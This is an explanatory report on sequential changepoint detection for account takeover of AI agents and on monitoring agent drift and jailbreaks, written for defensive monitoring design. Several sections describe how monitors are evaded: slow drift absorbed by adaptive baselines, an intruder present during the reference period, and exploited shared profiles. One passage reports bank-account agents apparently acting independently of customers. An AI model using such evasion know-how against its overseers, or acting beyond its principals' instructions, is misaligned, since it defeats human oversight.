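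*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes the need to choose a baseline. Its detector runs the bets against every possible baseline and raises an alarm only when the total against each one reaches the threshold. In effect, an alarm means that no single pattern explains the whole record well. The detector needs a long stretch of ordinary work before the change, because a thief who is present from the first instruction produces a record with a single pattern.

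They also calculate how much information a firm loses by not knowing the variance of its scores. If the variance is known and stays the same, a rise of δ standard deviations provides δ²/2 units of information per instruction. If the detector allows for any variance, this falls to ½ ln(1 + δ²). For δ = 0.671, the information drops from 0.225 to 0.186, which makes detection about 20% slower. For δ = 2, it drops from 2 to 0.8, and detection takes two and a half times as long. Saha and Ramdas show that, once false alarms are rare enough, a detector can avoid this loss by learning the whole distribution from a long history.

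### Learning what to watch for in text

A bet on sensitive instructions works only if the firm has chosen the right feature. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns the feature from the incoming texts. After each observation, the software estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to tell the texts before that date from those after it. It must commit to this classifier before the next text arrives. The bet wins if the new text looks more like the "after" group than ordinary texts in a calibration set do on average.

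The guarantee is only approximate because it assumes the calibration set represents ordinary text. In simulations, sets of 30 texts kept the ARL at or above its target, but sets of 10 did not when the target was 10,000. The classifier must never be trained on the calibration texts.

The researchers tested the method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and AI-drafted clinical notes. In the reviews, the share that mentioned a restaurant's ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. Monitors that learned what to look for detected this change faster than monitors with a fixed measure. The fastest used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, and soon settled on asking whether a review mentioned the ambiance. One fixed monitor was slow even though the researchers had given it a written description of the change. The clinical notes were written before and after a real software update that changed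 their whole structure. The fastest monitors on these notes were one based on embeddings and one that combined embeddings with the yes-or-no questions.

None of this involved instructions to an agent, and the injected changes were large. The theory also assumes independent observations. Cost may be another obstacle, since the version that uses a language model cost a median of $2.26 for a stream of up to 350 reviews. At that rate, monitoring 10,000 managers would cost roughly $23,000 every 17 working days.

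### Checking again and again

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate keeps to that rate only if the firm runs it once, not after every instruction.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured the effect of repeated checking on a system in which one language model, the "judge", grades the output of another. To detect changes in the judge, Li had it regrade items drawn at random from a fixed set of 200 that humans had graded. Each simulated stream had 1,200 positions, with one regrading at every fifth. After every regrading, a rolling z-test compared the average of recent results with the baseline at the 5% level. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams of chatbot answers and 67% of those of summaries. The e-process did so on about 3%, well within its limit of 10%.

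| Method | False alarms (answers) | False alarms (summaries) | Real update detected (answers) | Real update detected (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 67% | 73% | – |
| Page-Hinkley | 8% | 3% | 8% | 40% |
| E-process | 3% | 3% | 97% | 83% |

The real update replaced the judge with a newer model, which raised average grades by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li used 60 separate unchanged streams to set the threshold for Page-Hinkley, a method closely related to CUSUM. Page-Hinkley controlled false alarms but missed most of the updates. On answers, the e-process took a median of 498 positions, or about 100 regradings, to detect the update.

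The comparison favours the e-process in two ways. Li drew the regraded items at random, so successive results were independent as long as the judge stayed the same, whereas a manager's successive instructions are not independent. The change also came after only 60 regradings, so the e-process's single stake had little time to shrink.

If a language model scores the manager's instructions, an update to that model can change the scores while the manager's work stays the same. A firm could also use the fixed set to detect this, by regrading the same old instructions, because nothing the manager or a thief does can affect that set. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the system correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of answers and all 120 streams of summaries. To do this, it had to wait up to 300 positions after an alarm before attributing a change to the product.

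### When one instruction leads to the next

Successive instructions can depend on one another. For example, a manager who changes one supplier's bank details may have a list of ten to change. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, gives further reasons why successive exchanges with a language model are dependent. Users adapt to earlier answers, the results of one tool call shape the next request, and the context carries over from one exchange to the next. The standard ARL formulas do not hold under such dependence, as Bourazas's example showed.

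E-detectors allow for dependence between instructions, but only if each bet is fair given everything that came before it. Suppose 5% of the manager's instructions are sensitive overall, but 40% are sensitive when they directly follow another sensitive one. After one sensitive instruction, the original bet multiplies the money by 0.4 × 5.75 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 2.75, on average, so it is no longer fair and the guarantee no longer holds. Month-end also makes the bet unfair. If the sensitive share rises to 20% for three days, a dollar staked on the first morning typically passes $1,000 by the end of the third day, even though no thief is involved.

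Xie suggests monitoring the distribution of each score given the past. In this example, the firm would use 40% as the baseline after a sensitive instruction, and 20% at month-end. With 40% and a bet size of 1, a second sensitive instruction multiplies the money by 1.6, not 5.75. This restores the guarantee if the new percentages are right, but it also makes a burst of sensitive instructions from a thief count for less. Saha and Ramdas give a version for streams in which the chance of each event depends on the previous event. It can detect a change in how often one sensitive instruction follows another, even if their overall share stays the same.

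### How much can pass unseen

A detector can miss small changes, but its threshold limits how much deviation can accumulate without an alarm. If CUSUM has not raised an alarm, the average score over any n consecutive instructions must be below k + h/n, where k is the allowance subtracted from each score and h is the threshold. This bound follows from arithmetic, so it holds whether or not the scores are independent and regardless of who sends the instructions.

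The same reasoning applies to the bets. If the total is below $1,000, so is the current value of each dollar bet, whichever instruction it started on. The table shows the largest number of sensitive instructions that any stretch of the manager's account can contain without an alarm. The last column is for splitting each dollar equally between bets of size 5 and 1.

| Length of the stretch | Usual number | Bet size 5 | Bet size 1 | Half on each |
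|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 instructions (one day) | 1 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| 100 instructions (one week) | 5 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| 1,000 instructions (ten weeks) | 50 | 144 | 80 | 81 |

The large bet gives the tighter limit over a day, and the small bet does over ten weeks. Splitting the stake between them gives a limit nearly as tight as the better of the two at every length. Even so, an account could send about 30 sensitive instructions beyond its usual number in ten weeks without necessarily causing an alarm. The firm can multiply that number by the largest loss one such instruction can cause to get an upper limit on undetected losses of this kind, which gives it a reason to keep the loss from each instruction low.

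Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, found that continued mixture monitoring with the power to revoke access reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities when the adversary adapted to the monitor. This limits the excess harm but does not remove it.

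## When the principal's own work changes

A detector can be right that the pattern has changed even though the principal is still in control. People change jobs, close the books at quarter-end, travel and hire assistants, and any of these can change the detector's scores as much as a thief would. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), a survey of methods for data whose patterns change over time, gives two causes of such change for systems that detect strangers posing as a phone's owner: intruders adapt to avoid detection, and legitimate users change their behaviour.

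Legitimate changes probably far outnumber takeovers. Suppose each of the firm's 10,000 managers has one lasting change of work a year. The firm would then see about 833 legitimate changes a month and one takeover. If chance were the only cause of false alarms, half of all alarms would be real at an ARL of four million. If the detector also picks up every legitimate change, only one alarm in 835 is real. A higher threshold hardly helps, because it delays the alarms from legitimate changes without preventing them.

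### What each cause changes

| Cause | What usually changes | What usually stays the same | How long it lasts | Where the firm can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New role | Tasks, payees, amounts | Wording, device | Months or years | Personnel records |
| Quarter-end | Mix and number of tasks | Payees, wording | A few days | Accounting calendar |
| Travel | Hours, location | Tasks, payees | Days or weeks | Travel bookings |
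| Assistant shares the account | Wording, hours, mix of tasks | Payees | Months or years | Record of who has access |
| Another AI writes the instructions | Wording, speed, hours | Payees, amounts | Months or years | List of approved software |

Suppose the finance manager takes charge of supplier records. Payments, reports and email now each make up 20% of her instructions, ledger look-ups 15%, exports 10% and changes of bank details 15%. Under the log-likelihood ratios calculated earlier, the average for her instructions rises from −0.31 to +0.24, compared with +0.47 for the thief's. With a threshold of 9.2, her new job sets off an alarm after about 38 instructions, or two working days.

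The kind of task is then poor evidence of the cause. If a thief is in control, each instruction adds only about 0.05 to the log-likelihood ratio of "thief" against "new role". It would take about 56 instructions to make the thief 20 times as likely as the new role, so checking the personnel records is much faster.

Travel mostly affects the hours at which instructions arrive. If the manager flies from New York to Singapore and the detector keeps New York time, her morning instructions seem to arrive in the late evening. A thief in Singapore would produce the same shift, but the firm's travel bookings would not show a trip there.

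### AI agents in customers' bank accounts

Banks may have encountered the last cause in the table on a large scale. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an October article for the news site Axios, that major US banks had detected unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts. The customers had generally given the agents permission and their login details, which breaks most banks' rules but isn't theft. Some agents also appeared to act independently of the customer's instructions. Many banks could not tell whether a customer was directing the activity.

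The report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't give the number of accounts. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

The banks' public statements confirm only restrictions on outside AI agents, not detections. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi does not let these agents log in to customers' accounts or carry out transactions there. Bank of America is limiting their access while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and JPMorgan said it would block them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, issued guidance for its examiners in November,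 but the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) says the guidance is for evaluating banks' own use of AI.

An agent with permission can look like an intruder. Chase describes how banks can compare transactions with a customer's history and monitor typing speed, login frequency and mouse movements. An agent can change all of these while the customer remains in charge.

Login frequency alone could be enough for an alarm. Bank of America's data show that customers log on to their banking apps about twice every three days, according to Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025). A JPMorgan employee wrote that aggregators, which collect account data for other apps, log on several times a day. Suppose an AI agent raised a customer's logins from two every three days to four a day. If logins occurred independently at a steady rate, each day would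 add 3.8 units of evidence on average, and the sum would pass 9.2 on the third day.

Figures from the security vendor Arkose Labs suggest that most such agents are harmless. Arkose classed 77.4% of the AI agent sessions it saw between July and September 2026 as legitimate (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). Of the legitimate sessions, 97.7% included no verified disclosure of identity. One agent, Instinct, looked medium or high risk in 96.8% of its sessions because it used techniques common among attackers, yet Arkose linked none of them to an attack. These figures depend on Arkose's own judgement of what is legitimate.

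A firm has more control over its managers than a bank has over its customers. It can require them to register any AI that writes instructions and give that AI its own login. The detector can then keep a separate baseline for each AI.

### How fast a baseline should forget

The firm could also let the baseline adapt to the manager's new role. Under exponential forgetting, the baseline itself becomes an exponentially weighted average of the scores, in which the newest score has a weight of λ. A larger λ makes old instructions lose influence faster.

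Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the new role raises their average by 1. Suppose also that the detector uses k = 0.5 and an ARL of 10,000, which requires a threshold of about 7.4. After n instructions, (1 − λ)ⁿ of the rise remains above the baseline. Once this falls below 0.5, the sum tends to fall. The last column gives the highest level the sum would reach if every score equalled the new role's average and alarms did not reset the sum.

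| Weight of the newest score (λ) | The sum tends to rise for | Working days | Highest level of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 instructions | Less than 1 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 69 instructions | 3.4 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 693 instructions | 35 | 154 |
| 0 (frozen baseline) | As long as she has the role | – | No limit |

With λ = 0.01 and a restart after each alarm, average scores would set off only two alarms, at about the 18th and 55th instructions. With a frozen baseline, the new role would set off an alarm about every 15 instructions until somebody intervened.

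The same figures apply to an intruder whose instructions raise the average by 1. With λ = 0.05, the baseline usually adjusts to his instructions before the sum reaches the threshold. With λ = 0.01, the firm gets about two alarms. If it dismisses both as a change of duties, his instructions soon count as normal. If he leaves for a day and comes back, the baseline will still partly match his instructions.

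A patient intruder can delay detection by changing the account's pattern slowly. If he raises the average score by 0.0025 standard deviations per instruction, a baseline with λ = 0.01 ends up lagging the average by 0.0025/0.01, or 0.25. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 takes more than 500 instructions on average to detect such a small difference, and by then the average score has risen by more than 1.25 standard deviations. With a frozen baseline, the same intruder would usually set off an alarm within about 280 instructions.

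### Frozen, paired and confirmed baselines

An intruder cannot train a detector that uses a frozen baseline, but the baseline becomes less accurate as the manager's work changes. It suits accounts with stable duties and large possible losses, as long as someone updates it after each legitimate change.

Using two baselines that adapt at different speeds is a useful compromise. With λ = 0.01 for the fast baseline and 0.001 for the slow one, the slow baseline would usually expose the patient intruder within about 310 instructions. It would also keep raising alarms for 35 working days after the manager's change of role, long after the fast baseline had adapted. The pair therefore helps to separate sudden changes from gradual ones, but it can't distinguish innocent changes from malicious ones. To keep the joint ARL at 10,000, each detector needs an ARL of about 20,000, which adds only 0.7 to the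 threshold.

The firm could instead update the baseline only after someone confirms the change with the principal. Until then, the detector keeps the old baseline and stores the new instructions separately, so an intruder's instructions can't alter the baseline. After confirmation, the average for the new role can serve as a temporary baseline, as it does for a new account. If each manager's work has one lasting change per year, the firm would have to confirm about 42 changes each working day.

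Updating the baseline automatically but leaving out instructions that look suspicious slowly distorts it. Suppose the firm leaves out scores more than two standard deviations above the average. This lowers both the average and the standard deviation, so the next cut-off is lower and excludes more ordinary work. For normally distributed scores, repeated updates raise the excluded share from 2.3% to about 4.2%. An intruder's instructions still enter the baseline if their scores stay below the cut-off.

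### Separate baselines for separate goals

When changes in a principal's work are predictable, a detector can keep a separate baseline for each kind of work. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents as part of a broader system for controlling them. For each goal that an agent declares, the system records how often different events occur and tools are used, and in what order. It then compares recent behaviour with the baseline for the current goal using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. For continuous quantities such as response times, it uses a statistical test of whether recent and past values come from the same distribution.

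When an agent declares a new goal, MI9 adopts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour consistently matches the declaration. MI9 also checks outside information and monitors for attempts to manipulate the goal. It treats a departure from the baseline as a risk factor that may lead to closer monitoring or human review, not as a violation in itself.

MI9 detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 scenarios, but this is little evidence that its drift detector works, which Wang and colleagues did not test separately. Language models also wrote the scenarios and judged the results. Only four scenarios involved an insider threat, probably the category closest to a takeover.

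The idea would give the finance manager one baseline for ordinary days and another for quarter-end. The firm should take her current goal from its accounting calendar or personnel records, because a thief using her account could claim to be preparing an audit.

Even if the detector has the manager's goal right, a thief can be harder to detect when the manager's work changes. Suppose that exports and changes of bank details make up 5% of the manager's instructions on ordinary days and 20% at quarter-end, and 33% of instructions when a thief has taken over. If the detector looks only at this share, each of the thief's instructions provides 0.39 units of information on an ordinary day but 0.05 at quarter-end. With a threshold of 9.2, the detector would need about 24 instructions on ordinary days and almost 200 at quarter-end, but a three-day quarter-end contains only 60.

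### Colleagues and shared accounts

Comparing a manager with colleagues in the same role can show whether a change affects everyone. If 50 managers send 20 instructions a day each, their 1,000 instructions on the first day of quarter-end are enough to estimate a 20% share of sensitive tasks to within about 2.5 percentage points. The manager's own last quarter-end provides only 60 instructions. The detector can subtract the group's shift from her scores and run on what remains.

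The detector should not replace the principal's baseline with her group's average, because people in the same role differ. A manager who always handles difficult suppliers would look suspicious every day, while a thief who brought a quiet account's activity closer to the average might look less suspicious than its owner. When only one person changes role, comparing her with the group helps only by supplying a baseline for the new role. If thieves took over many accounts at once, subtracting the group's shift could hide them.

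An assistant who shares the account creates a different problem, since two normal patterns alternate. Suppose the assistant sends a quarter of the instructions and 30% of those are sensitive, compared with 5% of the manager's. A single baseline for the account would then be about 11% sensitive. If 33% of a thief's instructions were sensitive, each instruction would provide 0.17 units of information on average instead of 0.39, so detection would take more than twice as long.

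Keeping two profiles can make this worse if the detector judges each instruction by whichever profile fits it better. It would compare routine instructions with the manager's profile and sensitive ones with the assistant's. The thief's average score would then be −0.20, so the sum would tend to fall. Separate logins solve this problem because they identify which profile to use, and the average score for a thief with the manager's login is again 0.39. But a detector that used only this share would be almost unable to detect a thief who stole the assistant's login.

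### When the change comes before the baseline

All these methods need a reference period of instructions that show what is normal. If someone takes over the account during that period, their instructions become part of the baseline, as they would with a new account.

Suppose the firm learns the baseline from 400 instructions, but a thief sent the last 100, and his score 1 higher on average. The baseline average is then 0.25 too high, and mixing his scores with the principal's increases the standard deviation to 1.09. His later instructions appear to raise the average by only 0.69, which roughly doubles the detection delay with k = 0.5. If he sent half of the 400, the apparent rise is 0.45, which is below k, so the sum no longer tends to rise. If he sent all of them, there is no rise to detect.

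More data from the same period won't fix this. The firm can learn the baseline from an earlier period, compare the account with others in the same role, or ask the manager to review the sensitive instructions before it accepts the baseline. It can also search the reference period for a changepoint, though this won't help if the thief was active from the start of that period.

An experiment on conversations with AI models ran into the same problem. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three models 100-turn tasks, such as tracking a budget or warehouse stock. Accuracy averaged about 0.6 over turns 1 to 5 but fell to roughly 0.1 beyond turn 20. It also fell in the conversations meant as examples of normal behaviour, whose questions never became harder, so in most configurations no accuracy threshold kept false alarms to the 5% target. Detectors based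 on other measures of quality caught at most 11% of the planned changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

Şenol removed the early decline by giving the models a correct summary of the task instead of the full conversation. A CUSUM that compared accuracy with that of the first 30 turns detected 13 of 18 planned changes for GPT-4o-mini, with no alarms in 12 unchanged conversations. With the same thresholds, it detected 14 of 18 for Llama-3 70B but raised false alarms in three of 12 unchanged conversations. A reference period without the early decline helped, but thresholds set on one model did not work reliably on another, so a firm should be wary of copying thresholds between accounts.

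The study's lowest headline figure comes from an earlier experiment, in which models solved maths problems that arrived in pieces. Models solved fewer problems when they could see their own earlier replies than when they saw only the user's messages. Şenol replayed the completed conversations as a stream that switched from those where models saw only the user's messages to those where they could also see their own replies. With the detectors' thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the best configuration detected 6.7% of the switches, hardly more than that rate.

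Şenol monitored the quality of a model's replies, not a principal's instructions, so the 6.7% figure does not show how many takeovers a detector would catch. Some measures also moved the wrong way. The models' reasoning became more uniform and sometimes more coherent as their accuracy fell, which left little for a detector to flag if it was set to look for a drop in quality. A firm should therefore check that its scores rise when someone else uses an account, for example by having colleagues carry out realistic tasks in a test copy.

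The size of the change a detector can find also depends on the length of the stream. In Şenol's simulations of 100-turn conversations, a detector reached 80% detection within 33 turns only if accuracy fell by about 0.5. Pooling six conversations reduced the detectable fall to 0.2, and pooling 18 reduced it to 0.1. The manager's account produces 100 instructions a week and may have months of history, so the firm can learn her baseline from far more data. Pooling accounts would help the firm notice a change that affects many managers at once, such as an update to their AI assistant, but it would dilute the evidence of a takeover that affects only one manager.

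## What experiments have measured

There still appears to be no published field trial of changepoint detection on principals' own instructions, and *PromptPrint* evaluated each of its real prompts separately. The most useful substitutes are tests in which one person takes over a stream from another and the detector has a record of the first person's habits. Studies of people come closest to this, while the newer studies of agents and conversations mostly compare each stream with a pooled baseline of normal behaviour.

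### Commands from the wrong person

Around 2000, researchers began trying to use typed commands to detect "masqueraders", people who use someone else's computer account. For *Computer Intrusion* (2001), Schonlau and colleagues recorded 15,000 Unix commands from each of 70 people. They treated 50 as account owners and used each owner's first 5,000 commands as the baseline. They then planted blocks of 100 commands from the other 20 people among the owners' later commands.

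The six methods they compared caught between 34% and 69% of the planted blocks and wrongly flagged between 1% and 7% of the owners' blocks. A year later, Roy Maxion and Tahlia Townsend reanalysed the data with a simple classifier based on how often each person used each command. It caught about 62% of the planted blocks and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the owners' blocks, or about one false alarm per 7,700 commands.

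These recordings remain one of the closest parallels to a principal's instructions, because people gave the commands and each owner had a personal baseline. But the amount of data is very different, since the finance manager needs a year to send 5,000 instructions. The recordings also left out everything after the command's name, so a method could tell that someone had copied a file but not which file. This is like knowing that the manager paid somebody but not whom. The planted intruders were ordinary users doing their own work, so they are a poor guide to a thief who copies the owner's routine, or to one who wants something the owner never asks for.

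### Review accounts that change hands

Spammers sometimes buy an established account on a review site because its clean history makes their later posts look less suspicious. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Changed-Hands Online Review Accounts*, tried to detect such sales using only the account's text. Their method takes five consecutive reviews and measures how similar they are to every other run of five in the account, using words, parts of speech, punctuation and other features. If the account has been sold, the similarity should drop at the date of the sale. The method repeats this from every starting point and combines the results by vote to decide whether the account changed hands and when.

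No labelled collection of sold accounts existed, so the researchers made 350, each by joining the histories of two reviewers, and compared them with 350 untouched accounts. A typical account had about 40 reviews. The method detected 73% of the joined accounts from Amazon and 77% of those from Yelp. It also flagged about 21% of the untouched Amazon accounts and 12% of the Yelp ones, as calculated from its precision. At the lower rate, a firm with 10,000 managers would get about 1,200 false alarms from checking each account once.

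Estimating when the change occurred was harder. When an estimate had to fall within one review of the true date, the F1 score was only 0.16 on both sites. With a tolerance of five reviews either way, it rose to 0.69 for Amazon and 0.74 for Yelp. An error of five instructions would hardly matter for an agent that receives 20 a day. However, the method used each account's full history to make its estimate, so the study did not measure detection delay.

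The result on feature selection is probably the most useful one for agents. One pair of reviewers may differ in word length and another in sentence length, so Fei and colleagues selected features separately for each account. This raised the F1 score from 0.72 to 0.75 on Amazon and from 0.78 to 0.81 on Yelp. A detector that used only average sentence length was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A firm that uses one measure of style for all its managers could expect similarly low accuracy.

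### A phone with several owners

A family or a hospital team may share a phone, so a new user isn't always an intruder. In *Quickest Intruder Detection for Multiple User Active Authentication*, Perera, Fierrez and Patel (2020) tested a detector for shared phones that uses pictures from the front camera. For each registered user, the phone stores how well that person's pictures match one another and how well strangers' pictures match them. The detector computes a log-likelihood ratio for each new picture against every registered user and adds the smallest ratio to a running sum. A picture therefore counts as evidence of an intruder only if it fits none of the registered users.

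Each test joined videos of the registered users, followed by a video of an intruder, and used one picture every three seconds. One data set has 50 people filmed in three sessions, and the other has 44 people whose phones recorded them over two months. The table shows the average number of pictures the detectors needed to detect the intruder at a false-detection rate of 2%.

| Data | Detector | One registered user | Seven registered users |
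|---|---|---|---|
| Three sessions | Judges each picture alone | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Three sessions | Adds up evidence | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Two months of use | Judges each picture alone | 73 | 118 |
| Two months of use | Adds up evidence | 5.6 | 7.8 |

Adding up evidence helped most where single pictures were least reliable. On the harder data, it cut the delay for one registered user from more than three and a half minutes to about 17 seconds. On the easier data with a 5% false-detection rate, it made no difference, because one picture was usually enough.

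Having more registered users did surprisingly little harm, because an intruder's face seldom resembles any registered user's. The same rule of judging each observation by the profile that fits it best failed for the manager and her assistant. The rule is therefore safe only when the evidence can distinguish a stranger from every legitimate user, and wording and the kind of task seem unlikely to do that.

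Perera and colleagues also tested a version that skips some pictures. When the sum falls below zero, the detector skips pictures while the sum rises by a fixed amount per step until it returns to zero. On the easier data, this version examined only about 30% of the pictures and detected changes about as quickly as the full version. A firm that pays for a language model to score instructions could save money the same way, but a thief's first instructions might arrive while scoring is paused.

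The false-detection rate is hard to interpret. Perera and colleagues define it as the probability of an alarm before the intruder arrives. But with seven registered users, each data set provided only three different sequences of legitimate use, because the tests reused each sequence for every intruder. Three sequences are too few to measure a 2% probability, so the reported rate may be based on something else, such as individual pictures. The researchers also chose each user's registration pictures at random from the same recordings as the test pictures, which makes recognition easier than it would be with pictures taken months later.

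### An account taken over by a language model

*Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines* (Kumarage, Garland and colleagues, 2023) studies the case of a hijacked Twitter account whose new owner posts AI-written misinformation. Its method, StyloCPA, tracks measures of style such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary across a timeline of 25 tweets, and searches each measure for a changepoint. It reports a change of author if at least 15% of the measures contain one, and dates the change to the changepoint that most of those measures share.

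The researchers built 250 timelines that began with human tweets and switched to tweets from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which are small, early language models. StyloCPA dated the switch exactly in 82% of the timelines and to within two tweets in 89%. These results are much better than those for dating the sale of review accounts, although the two studies used different measures. The models probably had distinctive habits, since punctuation and the arrangement of words and sentences mattered more than vocabulary, and current models would be harder to recognise.

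Kumarage and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for this test, and StyloCPA, like the method for review accounts, processes the whole timeline before giving a result. When one user had too few tweets on the topic, the researchers filled the timeline with tweets from several users, so the baseline was not always one person's writing. On an agent's account, a principal who starts using an AI assistant could produce the same change in style.

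### Drift that breaks no rule

Fernandez proves that a firm cannot tell, from a rule check that examines each action separately, whether an agent's record still fits the behaviour expected when the firm approved the agent. The check returns 1 if any action in the record breaks a rule, and 0 otherwise. The proof needs only two records made up entirely of permitted actions, one normal and one not. The check returns 0 for both, so nothing calculated from its output can distinguish them.

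The theorem is correct, but it largely restates that a check that ignores history cannot detect anything that depends on history. Fernandez also overstates the case by claiming that every practical enforcement system ignores history. For example, a limit of five bank detail changes a day requires counting across instructions, and it would have stopped some of what the thief did in the finance manager's account.

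The proposed alternative is a frozen baseline taken from an agent's first 50 steps. The deviation score is a weighted sum of how much the mix of tools differs from the baseline (40%), how risky the tools are on average (35%) and how much the length of the delegation chain has changed (25%). A moving average smooths the score, and the detector raises an alarm when the smoothed score reaches 0.20. The main tests simulate three kinds of gradual drift, starting at step 50.

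| Simulated drift | Delay in a 300-step run | Delay in a 1,000-step run |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tools | 206 steps | 744 steps |
| Length of the delegation chain | 80 steps | 286 steps |
| Mix of tools after a change of context | 208 steps | 752 steps |

The paper's summary gives detection delays of 9 to 258 steps, but the two figures are counted from different points. The 258 steps are counted from the start of the run, and the delay after the drift began was 208 steps. The 9-step delay comes from a single run on n8n, a workflow automation tool, with a threshold of 0.30. In six runs on LangGraph, a framework for building agents, the average delay was 126 steps. A script chose the tools in those runs, so they did not test how a real language model behaves.

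The longer runs were slower, probably because they spread the same drift over more steps, so the drift took longer to become large enough to notice.

The rule checks recorded no violations in any run. No violation was possible in the main simulations, because the checks looked for two forbidden tools that were not among the six available to the agent, and for delegation chains longer than ten when the simulation never went beyond five. A more serious problem is that the paper gives no false-alarm rate. In Fernandez's worked example, ordinary behaviour scored 0.15 and drifted behaviour 0.22, but the paper does not show how often ordinary behaviour would pass 0.20 by chance.

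The simulations illustrate how an adaptive baseline can absorb a change. A second detector compared the agent's recent behaviour with its own history, and its score for the change in tools peaked at 0.39, then fell to 0.27 while the drift continued. The frozen baseline's score kept rising and ended lower, at 0.22, but the two scores are on different scales.

### Agents that fail partway through a task

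Much larger tests exist for agents that malfunction. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) collected 2,823 runs of agents using several models and frameworks, and deliberately caused failures in many of them, such as an endless loop, a series of tool errors or a switch to another goal. Dubey trained a small network with a memory on healthy runs to predict the next step, and used its prediction error as a novelty score.

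The monitor runs a separate CUSUM for the content of each step, the model's uncertainty and the actions taken, and uses the highest of the three sums. Averaging them would dilute a change that appears in only one. A firm could keep one sum for a principal's wording and another for payees and amounts, with higher thresholds because tracking more sums creates more chances of a false alarm.

Detection varied widely between collections of runs. The monitor caught 48–100% of loops and 66–86% of abrupt changes of goal in four of the five collections that contained them, but at most 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document. No monitor based on the surprise of single steps detected a slow change of goal.

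A threshold set on one group of runs can cause many more false alarms on another. Dubey usually set thresholds so that 5% of healthy runs would trigger an alarm. On a later set of runs at the normal settings, the monitor flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17%. When he increased the randomness of the model's output, it flagged 36%. A monitor trained on one model and used on another flagged 75% of healthy runs and ranked failures no better than chance, although retraining it on the second model restored most of its accuracy. Şenol had similar trouble when reusing thresholds across models.

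The monitor's memory helped only when runs continued well past the first mistake. On 1,882 runs collected by another team, the monitor caught 4.8% of failures with false alarms limited to 5%. In 61% of the failures, the run ended within three steps of the first mistake. When at least nine steps followed the mistake, the monitor caught 51% of failures, compared with 17% for a detector without memory.

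Exact checks did better than statistical monitoring on errors that a program can define. The monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs. On the same runs, a check that recalculated the agent's totals from the tool results caught 60% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share of failures caught to 96%. The finance manager's firm could similarly compare each new bank account with details that the supplier has confirmed by telephone, which needs no baseline.

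### Risk that builds up during a conversation

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a language model produce content it should refuse, and some attempts spread the request over several messages. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a model's internal state after each message, converts it to a risk score and adds up the scores with CUSUM. When the sum is high but still below the threshold, the system simulates harmful and harmless continuations and raises an early alarm if the two lead to very different sums.

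The main test used about 30,000 attack conversations, averaging five turns, and harmless conversations that GPT-4o wrote on the same topics. The system caught 89% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 7.9% of the harmless conversations. On average, the alarm came 1.1 turns before the model gave a harmful answer.

That lead depends on what counts as harmful. Yan and colleagues measured it to the first answer that at least two of three automatic classifiers judged harmful. If one classifier is enough, the alarm comes on average 1.5 turns after the first harmful answer. Anyone testing detection on a stolen account would also have to decide whether the harm begins with the first instruction, the first payment or the moment the bank sends the money.

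The baseline is the average risk score in harmless conversations, so it isn't specific to any user. This makes sense for jailbreaks, where the account's owner may be the attacker. But a thief who used the manager's account to request an ordinary supplier payment would score no higher than the manager, because the request itself is harmless.

### Changes inside one prompt or answer

Some attacks add machine-generated text to the end of a prompt. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) look for the point where this text begins. They score each token by the model's entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in its prediction of what comes next. They take the baseline from the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions to the model.

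The researchers tested 1,012 attack prompts and 1,012 harmless ones, chosen so that the two groups were about equally predictable to the model overall. On LLaMA-2-7B, the detector had an AUROC of 0.88 (the same measure as the AUC used earlier for *PromptPrint*) and an F1 score of 0.82. About 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks, and in every flagged attack the alarm came inside the added text. Judging by these figures, it also flagged roughly a fifth of the harmless prompts. The researchers set the threshold to maximise the F1 score on data that was half attacks, so a deployed system would need a higher threshold.

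Both this detector and the one in *SafeDream* subtract only a typical ordinary score, which is the same as setting k = 0. This does limited harm in a stream of five turns or one prompt, which ends before the sum can drift far. It would be a mistake on an account that a firm monitors for years. With independent normal scores, an ARL of 10,000 would require a threshold of about 99, and detecting a rise of one standard deviation would take about 100 instructions, compared with 15 when k = 0.5.

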